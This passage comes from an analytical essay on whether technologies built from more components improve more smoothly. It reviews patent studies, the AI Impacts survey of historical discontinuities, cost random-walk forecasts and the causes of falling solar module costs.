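Technologies whose patents contained fewer of these keywords tended to improve faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the keyword count was +0.56 (p = 0.002), a result that would be rare if the two were unrelated. The keyword count accounts for about 31% of the variation in rates. The 2016 model implies that the correlation should be imperfect, because the rate also depends on how performance changes with the size of the design. When Basnet and Magee repeated the calculation on 20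 random groups of 14 technologies, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.81.

Those groups show that no single technology produced the result, but not that the keywords measure interactions, since every calculation used the same words. Another possibility is that patents on high-power machines mention failures and leaks more often than patents on information-processing devices, and that information technology improves faster for other reasons as well. The study also measured the average amount of interaction, whereas the exponent in the McNerney model depends on the worst bottleneck. It supports the general claim that interactions slow progress but not the exact formula.

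Malhotra and Schmidt (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, which compares 12 low-carbon energy technologies. They argued that some became cheaper faster than others because the technologies differ in design complexity and in how much each installation must be customised. They added that researchers measure design complexity in several ways and should work out how the measures differ.

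### No test of the smoothness prediction

The findings on patents and low-carbon energy are about how fast technologies improve. There appears to be no published test of whether technologies with more tied bottlenecks improve more smoothly. Even the link to speed was still unsettled in 2020, when *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* described the complexity of interactions between components as "conjectured" to determine differences in improvement rates.

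Testing how smoothly a technology improves takes more information than testing how fast it improves. A keyword count can approximate the average amount of interaction, but showing whether one component is the worst or ten are tied takes a full matrix for each technology. Other measures of complexity don't help much. Broekel (2019), in *Using structural diversity to measure the complexity of technologies*, scored 655 technologies by how European patents combine technical categories. He checked the scores against four commonly accepted facts, such as that complex technologies need more research and more collaboration, but none of the four concerns how steadily a technology improves.

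A test would also have to separate smoothness from speed of improvement. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) finds that technologies that improve faster also fluctuate more around their trend, though it reports no prior reason to expect this. A simple technology with few interactions could therefore look erratic just because it improves quickly.

Two studies from 2026 come closest, but neither counts bottlenecks. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) analysed 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including superconductors, protein structures, AI benchmarks, programming contests and Formula 1 racing. In all nine, new records came in bursts separated by long pauses. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the wait for the next one tended to be.

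Pure random search of Muth's kind does not fit these data, because it produces long pauses but too few records and no bursts. Going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 adds only about 2.3 records on average. Yin and Wang's model, in which a solution is the weighted sum of an unlimited number of components, fits better. Most innovators work on one component of the best existing solution until they improve it and then move on to the next, while a few start again from scratch. The number of records grows roughly in proportion to n/ln n, where n here is the number of attempts, so the same tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the number of records by about 7.5.

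This suggests that having many components doesn't eliminate pauses. It is weaker evidence about large jumps, because Yin and Wang studied when records occur, not how big they are. If a solution has many small components, improving one sets a record but barely changes the total. For example, a Formula 1 lap record can stand for a long time and then fall by a few hundredths of a second.

M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, examined the size of the steps. They followed 29 attributes of electronic components, such as the clock speed of memory chips, using 1.74 million records from distributors' catalogues. They tracked the level that only the best 1% of a year's products reached, so that a single odd product could not set the record. They counted a substantial advance when this level rose by more than about 26% between one observation and the next.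 They found that 77.8% of the episodes of substantial advance lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with such an advance, the first step accounted for an average of 79.3% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Individual attributes of electronic parts therefore often improve in steps. But the threshold makes this result more likely, because an attribute that improved by 20% every year would never count as advancing. All 29 metrics are single attributes, so the study includes no aggregate metric, such as the cost of a whole device, to compare them with.

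### What the model leaves out

The McNerney model treats a technology's cost as the sum of its components' costs. McNerney and colleagues point out that it works equally well for any performance measure that is a sum over components. It does not cover metrics for which one failed step ruins the result, or records that several rival technologies compete to hold. A technology's cost can therefore improve smoothly while its ability to work at all changes suddenly.

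The model also assumes that inventors draw new costs at random, learn nothing from earlier failures and do not start from the current design. Real engineers usually know which part is limiting progress and concentrate on it, whereas inventors in the model make as many attempts on a part that hardly matters. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better than the model, and that drawing new versions close to the existing one could change the predictions.

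The range of possible costs is also fixed in the McNerney model. Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, had already allowed that range to move, treating applied research as a search among known possibilities and basic research as what shifts them. In their steady state, the long-run rate of progress depends on basic research, and the amount of applied research determines only how far technology in use lags behind what is known. In such a model, a sudden advance in basic science could open up better versions of many components at once, which cannot happen in the McNerney model.

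The model also keeps the pattern of links between components fixed, although good engineers often set out to change it. Basnet and Magee recount the engineer Daniel Whitney's comparison of computer chips with machines that handle large amounts of power. Chip designers can deliberately isolate parts from each other electrically, but the parts of a jet engine have to be matched to transfer power efficiently, and heat and vibration from one part affect the others. Removing links can lower d* and speed up improvement. It could also change how many components are tied as bottlenecks, so improvement might become smoother or jumpier even if the number of components stays the same.

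Applying the model to a real product raises the same counting problem as in Gabaix's work on firms. An engineer can draw up the matrix for a few large systems, such as "fuel system" and "electrical system", or for thousands of individual parts, and the two versions will generally give different values of d*. The number of tied bottlenecks can also change with the level of detail. Analysts also can't observe the number of attempts directly, so they have to use a proxy such as total production, research spending or time.

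The model also has no common factor. In a real factory, a sudden drop in electricity prices might make two tied bottlenecks cheaper at once, and the total cost would fall about as sharply as if there were only one.

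## Historical surveys of sudden jumps

No survey appears to have counted the components of many technologies and then checked whether those with more components improved more smoothly. The nearest substitutes are surveys of past jumps. AI Impacts carried out the largest and sorted its metrics by what they measure, which gives some indirect evidence about components.

### How AI Impacts chose its cases

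AI Impacts deliberately collected technologies that seemed to have advanced abruptly, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. Its researchers drew on their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which they offered a bounty in 2015. For each technology they chose one or more metrics, preferring those with available data. This produced 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the energy of particle accelerators.

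The researchers found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, in 20 of the 38 trends, and 39 of the 88 were large (a hundred years or more). They judged only 20 to be robust, meaning clearly outside the past trend, and 14 of those were also large. Ten events produced these 14, because one event can move several related metrics.

| Event | Metric | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
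| Great Eastern, 1858 | Largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers or weapons across the Atlantic | 351 (weapons) |
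| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

All of these metrics are records, and none is a sum or an average. That fits the arithmetic of records, but it is weak evidence because most of the 38 trends are also records.

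The researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the survey can't show how common jumps are in technology generally. They call their figures a loose upper bound. Even in this sample, most progress was not sudden. On average, large robust discontinuities accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend, and 38% in trends that had at least one.

Selection probably affected some types of metric more than others, which makes comparisons between types less reliable. People nominate a tower because it broke the height record by a wide margin, so the height series already contains a jump when it enters the survey. The series on syphilis deaths is included because penicillin is famous.

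### Jumps by type of metric

AI Impacts classified each metric by its subject and by how closely it tracks what people want from the technology. "Technical" metrics concern basic physical quantities, and "product" metrics concern usable goods. A "feature" is a benefit other than the technology's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. A "performance proxy" closely tracks that purpose, such as how much cotton one person can gin (remove the seeds from) in a day.

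| Type of metric | Trends | Discontinuities per trend | Large discontinuities per trend | Trends with any discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 81% |
| Technical features | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 50% |
| Product performance | 6 | 0.3 | 0 | 33% |
| All other types | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 13% |

This evidence is mixed. Overall performance usually depends on more things than a single feature does, so the hypothesis predicts that product performance should improve more smoothly than product features, and it did. The hypothesis also predicts that technical features should be the jumpiest of all, because a basic physical quantity depends on the fewest parts, but they had less than a quarter as many discontinuities per trend as product features. The technical features are the eight physics trends that made Grace doubt the hypothesis when she proposed it.

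Nobody on the project coded the number of parts, so the table tests the hypothesis only if the types are a good stand-in for part counts. For the technical features they are a poor one. AI Impacts' case summaries reproduce the totals in that row exactly if the eight trends are these:

- the warmest superconducting temperature, with four discontinuities
- the group index of light, which measures how much a medium slows a pulse of light, with two
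- the energy per weight of explosives, with one
- the intensity of artificial light, with one
- the delay of a light pulse, with none
- three measures of particle accelerator performance, with none

A particle accelerator has many parts. All eight discontinuities fall in trends that rest on one material or one physical process. Sorted this way, the technical features support the hypothesis rather than contradict it. This is only suggestive, because anyone who sorts them now already knows which ones jumped, and the eight trends cover only five technologies.

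The high figure for product features may come largely from two groups of related series. Four overlapping series on the height of structures had between five and eight discontinuities each, and two series on the size of Royal Navy ships had 17 between them. If AI Impacts classed all six as product features, as its examples suggest, they account for 37 to 49 of the 73 discontinuities in that row. The other ten trends would average between 2.4 and 3.6, which is still higher than the average for any other type.

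Counting overlapping series separately also means counting some events several times. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of trend in both series on the tallest structure ever built, and 54 years ahead in the series on the tallest freestanding structure still in existence. The first figure is so large because, for more than four thousand years, nobody built anything over 20% taller than the tallest pyramid.

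Builders surely learned a lot in those four thousand years, so the height record was a poor guide to what they could do. Korzekwa (2022), who worked on the survey, makes this point in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*. He writes that many of the jumps in structure height and ship size seem to have happened mainly because somebody had the means and the desire to build something big, using methods and materials that were already available.

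That suggests the table may reflect how hard people push each metric rather than how many parts it depends on. Grace asked whether jumps are more likely in metrics that few people are trying to maximise. If nobody is pushing a feature to its limit, one determined builder can leap ahead, whereas in a metric that everybody cares about, rivals will already have taken the easy gains. Features differ from overall performance in both effort and number of parts, and 38 trends are too few to separate the two effects.

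The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, shows how one feature can improve suddenly at the expense of others. It sent shells about 25 miles up, when the previous record in the data was about one mile. But it had a small payload, needed new barrels often and was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The Germans wanted to frighten Parisians, and Grace suspects that such a shot had been feasible for some time but not worth the trouble. A metric that also counted payload, accuracy and barrel life would probably not have jumped.

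The low figure for product performance is uncertain because it is based on only two discontinuities in six trends, and AI Impacts left out two other candidates. Cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 look more than a thousand years ahead of trend in the amount of cotton each worker could process, but AI Impacts suspected that it was missing data on earlier machines. Counting both would raise the figure from 0.3 to 0.7 discontinuities per trend.

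All five discontinuities among the other types came from one trend, evidently the number of books produced in Western Europe. This metric looks like a counterexample because it aggregates every book, but the series has only one point every fifty or a hundred years between 600 and 1800. Grace notes that a noisy series with such gaps will sometimes have a point a century ahead of the best-guess curve.

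Most of these problems affect the weaker discontinuities, so the large robust ones are a useful check. Two of the 14, the nuclear weapon and YBa2Cu3O7, belong to technical features. The other 12 appear to belong to product features, because the performance metrics had no large discontinuities and Grace did not consider the ones in book production robust. That makes 0.75 per trend for product features, 0.25 for technical features and none for performance. The order is the same as before, but the gap is smaller and the counts are very small.

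### The same event on a narrow and a broad metric

Comparing types of metric mixes up different inventions from different centuries. A fairer comparison takes one invention and measures it twice.

Over roughly the thousand years before 1945, explosives improved from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. At a fourfold gain per millennium, that jump would have taken about 5,600 years, and AI Impacts calculates about 7,000. AI Impacts found no clear progress in cost per unit of explosive power, though it calls the evidence weak. The weight of a bomb's explosive is one component of what it takes to destroy a target. The cost also includes producing the uranium or plutonium, which was slow and very expensive.

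The hypothesis fits this case well, but the smooth metric would have misled anyone who relied on it. The war changed because one aircraft could now destroy a city, and weight limits what an aircraft can carry. How smoothly a metric improves does not show whether it is the metric that matters.

The first transatlantic telegraph is similar. Until 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was a ship that took over a week. The cable could carry 98 words in 16 hours, which put the speed of a 140-character message 2,085 years ahead of trend. But the ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years ahead of trend between 1840 and 2015 in telecommunications bandwidth multiplied by distance, which measures how much information a system can carry and how far.

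This comparison has two weaknesses. The bandwidth series covers only telecommunications, so it compares cables with other cables and leaves out letters carried by ship. The series is also smooth only under a generous reading of the trend. Performance doubled every six years before optical fibre and every two years after it. Korzekwa says he is unsure how to treat this change, since a double exponential (a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially) fits the whole period.

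Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was 10 to 25 years ahead of the previous trend in the amount of cotton one person could process in a day. AI Impacts doubts that it was a large discontinuity in the cost of ginning relative to the value of the cotton, though it may have been a moderate one. American cotton production was already rising just as fast before Whitney's gin, and people kept using other methods for at least sixty years afterward.

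For penicillin, the researchers found no jump on either the narrow or the broad metric. Between 1916 and 2015, US deaths from syphilis showed no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and they fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. Deaths depend on how many people catch the disease, seek treatment and complete it, as well as on the drug. But among patients who took it, penicillin was apparently not much more effective than its predecessor, which doctors had nicknamed the "magic bullet". Its main advantage was that treatment was much less unpleasant. AI Impacts looked briefly for a jump in the total burden of treatment, including side effects, but found no clear one, because the burden had already been falling fast from the days, not long before, when doctors used mercury or deliberately infected patients with malaria.

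Two cases are fairly good examples of a jump that appears on a narrow metric but not on a broader one. The cotton gin is a weaker example, and penicillin is not an example. In all three examples, the data for the broader metric are worse, which makes a jump easier to miss.

### Poor first versions and fast gains

Korzekwa describes a pattern that would produce this difference. He argues that the first version of a new device nearly always has little practical use, but that the device then improves quickly. Engineers trying to reach a milestone improve the few properties it requires and sacrifice others. For example, the builders of a wartime bomber had to optimise for range to get it across the Atlantic, and could give up its ability to carry bombs. The plane took the shortest reasonable route and crash-landed in Ireland.

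He gives several other examples. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first telegraph cable failed completely after three weeks. The first equipment for purifying penicillin did not make enough to save the first patient, and the spot from the first laser was too faint to photograph for publication.

If this pattern is typical, a narrow metric jumps on the day of the breakthrough, while a metric of overall usefulness barely moves at first and then climbs faster as engineers fix shortcomings in the other properties. Transatlantic speeds show this later acceleration. They doubled over roughly 300 years of sailing ships, doubled again in about 50 years of steamships, and doubled twice in less than 40 years of aircraft. Grace noticed something similar across the survey. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once,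 and in 14 of those 15, at least one sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

According to Korzekwa, rapid progress also tends to come before a famous invention, which often makes the calculated jump smaller. For example, steamship crossing times on the Atlantic fell by a factor of four during the century in which the telegraph and the aeroplane first crossed the ocean.

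The first nuclear weapon is his clearest exception because it was devastating from the start. He attributes this to wartime secrecy and scarce material, which forced the designers to solve the practical problems before they tested anything. Grace also notes that a nuclear chain reaction needs a critical mass, which leaves little room for a weak first version. Energy per weight rose another thousandfold by 1960.

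Korzekwa thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that at least one of his patterns is mostly wrong. Most of his examples began as candidates for the AI Impacts survey, which favoured inventions with a clear metric and an obvious date. He also names computer hardware as a counterexample to the acceleration, because it has improved remarkably smoothly through major changes in the underlying technology.

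### Flights, missiles and superconductors

The 1919 flight was a jump even though aeroplanes have many components and engineers were improving them step by step. It was a jump because it required a range of about 1,600 miles without landing.

The Wright Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend for ships, too little for AI Impacts to count as a sudden jump. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown had a plane with enough range in 1919, they crossed in about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. The jump was large because the record for crossings reflected sixteen years of progress in aircraft all at once.

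Intercontinental missiles had to bring a jump in speed, for a related reason. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so its range depends on the speed it reaches before its engines cut out. Grace calculates, ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, that crossing the Atlantic at its narrowest takes about 7,000 knots. The record-setting aircraft of 1945 averaged 288 knots. Any missile that could make the crossing would therefore be far faster than aircraft, unless aircraft had reached similar speeds first. Grace adds that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted the jump.

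Four of the ten events with large robust discontinuities involve speed across the Atlantic, so thresholds like this account for a good part of the list. The flight and the missile would both have looked like gradual progress on a metric without the range requirement, and the number of components made no difference in either case.

The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts is the closest thing in the survey to a metric with a single component. Mercury, the first known superconductor, was found in 1911 to superconduct below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). The record then rose slowly. Physicists took the 1957 theory that explained superconductivity to mean that nothing would superconduct above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found that a ceramic, LaBaCuO4, superconducted at around that temperature, which was 26 years ahead of trend. A year later, researchers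 found that YBa2Cu3O7 superconducted at over 90 kelvin.

The record had four discontinuities of ten years or more by 1993, the most of any technical feature, as the hypothesis predicts for a metric that depends on one material at a time. However, the discoveries were not independent. The 1986 ceramic, a surprising result in basic science, drew researchers to a whole family of similar materials, and by 1988 the record was around 125 degrees.

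### Chess and image recognition

The survey includes two AI trends, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years or more. The first is the year-end rating of the best chess program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list from 1984 to 2018. The point that stands out most, in 2008, was about four years ahead of trend. A program's strength depends on how fast it searches, how well it judges positions and what hardware it runs on, so the hypothesis predicts smooth progress.

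The ratings use the Elo system, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts the result of their games. Analysts disagree on whether to plot the rating itself or its exponential, which makes steady progress look explosive. *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues for the rating because chess officials adopted it long before the AI debate and divide players into classes of equal width, 200 points each. The choice hardly affects how many years ahead of trend a jump appears. If the rating rises in a straight line, its exponential grows by a constant percentage, so AI Impacts would extrapolate an exponential trend and get the same number of years.

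The post also predicted that chess ratings would soon level off on either scale as programs approached perfect play, so a smooth past trend did not guarantee that the next decade would be smooth too. The test was not very sensitive either, because a ten-year discontinuity in a 34-year series is equivalent to almost 30% of all the progress.

The second AI trend is the share of images that the best program mislabelled in the ImageNet contest. AlexNet, a neural network, won in 2012 by a margin that changed the field. AI Impacts found that it was less than ten years ahead of trend, whether the researchers used the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse. Grace puts the lead at only a few years.

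We can learn very little about smoothness from this result, because the researchers had only two earlier years of contest data. To be ten years ahead, AlexNet would have had to make far more progress in one contest than all entrants had made since the contest began. An error rate also can't fall below zero, which limits how far ahead any program can get. The outcome looks more like a big step in a young, fast-moving metric, the kind of step that analysts now measure in months of progress.

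### Fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list

AI Impacts could not estimate how common jumps are because it had deliberately searched for them. To avoid this problem, *Techprior database broad vs specific categories* (Sempere, 2020) codes fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, which editors presumably did not compile by looking for abrupt change. Sempere relied mostly on each technology's Wikipedia article to judge whether there had been a discontinuity and how big it was.

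He concluded that 19 of the 50 technologies had a sudden jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He rated the jumps in 12 technologies (24%) as big: aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, the car, the transistor and the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA. He guessed that about a third of those 12, or 4 of the 50 (8%), would pass AI Impacts' stricter test for a large robust discontinuity.

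Sempere also divided the technologies into broad fields, such as aviation and cryptography, and narrower ones, such as hearing aids and the telescope. He classified each by whether it had more than one broad subcategory and by his own sense of how broad it felt.

| Size of the discontinuity | 21 broad fields | 29 narrower fields |
|---|---|---|
| Big | 24% | 24% |
| Medium | 29% | 10% |
| Small | 14% | 28% |
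| None | 33% | 38% |

Broad and narrower fields were equally likely to have had a big discontinuity. Medium discontinuities were more common in the broad fields, although they should be less common there if breadth smooths progress. But the gap comes from six cases against three, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in the same direction about one time in ten.

The comparison is also only loosely related to the hypothesis. Sempere asked whether a jump had happened anywhere in a field's history, and a broad field has more places where one can happen. He did not average progress across each field, which is what would smooth it. Narrower fields can also have as many components as broad ones. A telescope has many parts, while aluminium, which he counted as a broad field, jumped because two chemical processes made the metal cheap.

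His coding was quick and subjective, as he acknowledges. He coded aviation as big because the Wright brothers were "more analytical and capable than any before them". He coded petroleum as big because its use took off around 1850, which is a jump in adoption and not necessarily in quality. The list includes perpetual motion machines, which have never worked. The transistor is big and the diesel car medium in his main table, but they are swapped in the table that separates broad from narrower fields. This doesn't change the percentages, because both are among the narrower fields.

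A comment on Sempere's post by a researcher from the AI Impacts project provides a rough check on his judgments. The researcher counted eight technologies that both surveys had covered. Sempere had considered seven of them plausibly big, while the AI Impacts team had found discontinuities in three, all large and robust. They disagree partly because Sempere also counted jumps that nobody can measure. He thought AI Impacts discarded real discontinuities, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press, for lack of good data.

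### Whether some metric is always smooth

Another commenter on Sempere's post thought the exercise close to useless for judging the risks of AI. The commenter argued that a historian who searches enough archives and tries enough variables can find some measure on which almost any event was continuous, even the Industrial Revolution or the coronavirus pandemic, so finding one is uninformative. A better question, in the commenter's view, is whether the change was abrupt for other people who had to respond to it. European ships grew gradually, for example, but their arrival was still abrupt for the Aztecs.

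Sempere replied that he had not sought out smooth metrics. He had counted radar as a big discontinuity, even though engineers improved it through several versions during the Second World War, because progress was so fast and German submarines were unprepared for it. He added that if he had been biased towards continuity, his count of 12 out of 50 would be too low, so it would still be a lower bound.

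The reply works for his own survey, but the problem remains and also exists in reverse. Grace acknowledged in a footnote that one can define arbitrarily many similar trends, so the number of events deserves more weight than the number of trends. Someone who wants a jump can keep adding conditions to a metric until an invention is the first to satisfy them, as the range requirement did for the transatlantic flight. This problem is especially serious for the hypothesis, because an analyst who believes it can look at both metrics and then call the smooth one "broad" and the jumpy one "narrow".

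However, the two biggest jumps in round-the-world travel that Sempere measured in *Discontinuous Progress* are large whether one extrapolates the travel time or its logarithm. The switch to liners and trains in 1870 was 740 years ahead of trend on one scale and 1,986 on the other, and the jump of 1586 was 203 or 240 years ahead. The choice of scale determines whether a jump counts only for a smaller one, Gagarin's orbit.

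A similar dispute now exists over AI progress. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares two graphs of the same progress. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, rises in a shallow straight line, while METR's time horizon curves sharply upwards. The essay argues that the time horizon is roughly an exponential function of the total score on METR's tasks. The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all earlier progress if capability were proportional to the time horizon, but would be ordinary if capability were proportional to the index.

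Both graphs are correct. The difference between them comes from the scale rather than the number of components, because each summarises performance on many tasks.

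## Cost and performance series, and what each component contributed

Several research groups have collected whatever series they could find, usually a product's cost by year, rather than starting from famous inventions. These series give a fairer view of ordinary progress. Most contain no big jumps, but nearly all track a product's total cost, which is the sum of the costs of many components.

### Costs as a random walk

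In *How predictable is technological progress?*, J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond started with 66 technologies, including industrial chemicals, computer memory, cookers and beer, which they chose mainly because data existed. They dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, such as nuclear electricity, leaving 53.

They describe each technology with two numbers. The drift is the average yearly change in the logarithm of its cost, and the volatility is the standard deviation of the yearly changes around that average. When they are small, both can be read as percentages. US cars had a drift of −8% and a volatility of 5%, so in about two years out of three their cost fell by between 3% and 13%. Each year works as follows:

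log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + random shock

In this model, called a random walk with drift, shocks are permanent. If the cost falls 20% further than expected in one year, the forecast for every later year is 20% lower too. In the usual alternative, the cost returns to a fixed trend line after a lucky or unlucky year. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

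To test the model, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, up to 20 years ahead, estimating the drift each time from the previous five yearly changes. Errors grow with the number of years ahead because shocks accumulate and a small mistake in the drift adds up year after year. If the forecaster uses m yearly changes to look τ years ahead, the expected squared error is proportional to τ + τ²/m. With five past changes, the typical error is therefore five times as large at ten years as at one year, and nine times as large at twenty. Real errors grew in this pattern but were larger, because years of unusually fast progress tended to follow one another. Once the model allowed for that, it matched the data well.

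Forecasts are still very uncertain when the trend is steady. Solar modules had become about 10% cheaper each year and cost 82 cents per watt in 2013. The model gave a 5% chance that they would cost more than 82 cents in 2030. Its formula gives a middle forecast of about 15 cents for 2030, with a 95% range from 2 cents to $1.18.

Farmer and Lafond found little evidence that extreme errors were more common than a normal distribution predicts. If that is right, a jump of the kind AI Impacts counted is almost impossible in most of these series. Getting ten years ahead of trend in a single year would take a shock 16 times the usual size for cars and almost 7 times the usual size for solar modules. Primary aluminium is the exception. Its cost fell by only 2% a year with a volatility of 8%, so it would need a shock 2.5 times the usual size, which a normal distribution produces about once in 160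 years.

According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), cost forecasts based on cumulative production are only slightly better than those based on time, and the two usually miss in the same direction by a similar amount. Unexpected surges in production therefore probably explain little of the volatility in costs.

### Does volatility fall with the number of parts?

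Nobody seems to have run a regression to test whether metrics that combine more components improve more smoothly. Farmer and Lafond's table lists each technology's volatility but not its number of components. A fair test would also have to compare technologies that improve at about the same rate, because the line volatility = 2% + 0.76 × yearly improvement accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility.

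The table allows a few such comparisons by eye. Seven chemicals improved by 8% a year, the same rate as cars, with volatilities from 5% for vinyl chloride to 15% for phthalic anhydride. Cars had a volatility of 5%, matching the lowest of the seven, as the hypothesis predicts. But solar modules, which also have many components, improved by 10% a year with a volatility of 15%, higher than that of any chemical improving at the same rate. Black-and-white televisions improved by 7% a year with a volatility of 8%, in the middle of the range for chemicals improving at that rate.

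Three products can't settle the question, and a chemical is a poor example of a single component because its cost includes raw materials, energy and a plant with many process steps. A proper test would need a cost breakdown for each technology. One could use the cost shares to calculate how many equal parts the cost behaves like, then regress the logarithm of volatility on the logarithms of that number and the improvement rate. The coefficient on the number of parts should be −0.5 if components change independently and near zero if a common factor drives them all.

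Combining ten independent, equal parts would reduce volatility to about a third, but the seven chemicals already differ threefold in volatility, so the sample would have to be fairly large. The series are also short, as few as eight years for one chemical, so each volatility is a rough estimate.

### Straight lines and staircases

Researchers at MIT have collected data on performance rather than cost. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) fitted an exponential to each of 30 series and reported R², the share of the variation in log performance that the fitted curve explains. R² was at least 0.90 for 21 of the 30 series.

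The worst fit, 0.73, was for the highest superconducting temperature, which depends on one material. Passenger aircraft, which have many parts, scored 0.98 on the number of passengers carried times speed. These two results seem to support the hypothesis, but others contradict it. Permanent magnets also depend on one material but scored 0.96, and CT scanners are complicated machines but scored 0.78.

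R² is also a poor measure of smoothness. It depends on how much a technology improved as well as how steadily, so hybrid corn, whose yield rose by only 1.2% a year, had a low R² of 0.80. The superconductor series has only seven points. Triulzi and Magee fitted their curves only to points that set a new record, which leaves out years without improvement.

The marketing scholars Sood and Tellis describe technological improvement as sporadic, with long periods of no progress followed by spurts. Gas-discharge lamps, for example, barely improved for almost 20 years, and arc-discharge lamps overtook them. Then a substantial improvement put gas discharge back in the lead.

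Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, turned this into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. It predicts how long a technology will go without improving and how big its next step will be, using its own history and that of other technologies. They tested it on 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, printers and car batteries, and held back the most recent five years of each series. The model predicted those years better than traditional S-shaped curves. Technologies that usually went longer between steps also took larger ones. When more technologies competed in a market, each tended to improve in smaller steps with longer waits.

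The staircases and the straight lines don't really conflict. Sood and colleagues recorded the performance of the best commercial product on one feature, such as dots per square inch for printers, and this can't change in a year when nobody sells a better one. On a chart that covers decades, a staircase with many small steps looks like a line. An average cost, by contrast, can move every year, even if the best product stays the same.

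### What made solar modules cheaper

A technology's cost can fall steadily while the reasons for the decline change. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) wrote the cost per watt of a module as an equation and applied it to three different years. In 2015 dollars, modules cost $29.07 per watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012.

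Dividing the credit is difficult because the variables multiply each other. Module efficiency, the share of sunlight that a module turns into electricity, rose from 8% to 13% between 1980 and 2001, which by itself cuts the cost per watt by 38%. That would have saved $11.18 per watt if it had come before the other changes, when modules were expensive, but only $2.55 if it had come after them. Kavlak and colleagues treat all the changes as gradual and simultaneous, and attribute $5.96 per watt to efficiency.

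| Change | Share of the fall, 1980–2001 | Share of the fall, 2001–2012 | Share of the fall, 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher module efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Cheaper silicon | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Less silicon used | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Fewer faulty products | 7% | 7% | 7% |
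| Other changes in factory costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |
| Total fall per watt | $24.99 | $3.00 | $27.99 |

The last column is mostly similar to the first because nearly all the dollar savings came before 2001. The cost fell faster in percentage terms after 2001, mainly because factories got larger.

Kavlak and colleagues also split the cost into three parts, so one can calculate how fast each fell per year to help judge whether the total fell more smoothly.

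| Part of the cost | Yearly fall, 1980–2001 | Yearly fall, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 13.2% | 11.8% |
| Other materials | 9.3% | 6.6% |
| Costs that depend on factory size | 6.2% | 15.2% |
| Whole module | 8.9% | 11.4% |

The total cost fell at a steadier pace than two of its three parts, because slower progress on materials partly offset a much faster fall in factory costs. Silicon, the third part, was steadier than the total. This modestly supports the hypothesis, but three snapshots can show only whether the long-run pace was steady.

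They also miss the largest known disturbance, a silicon shortage between 2005 and 2008, when the price of silicon surged. It had come back down by 2012. Silicon made up about 14% of the cost in both 2001 and 2012. If its price tripled at that share, a module would cost 28% more, which would undo about two and a half years of progress at 10% a year. A component can therefore noticeably disturb the total even if it is a small part of it.

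How much credit each change gets depends on the cost equation used. An earlier study by Gregory Nemet attributed 46% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2001 to larger factories, compared with 8% here, partly because it treated all costs as depending on factory size. Green (2019), in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, makes the more basic objection that the method overlooks chance interactions between people and events, without which he thinks solar power would probably still be expensive. If so, the many small contributions in the table may share a few causes.

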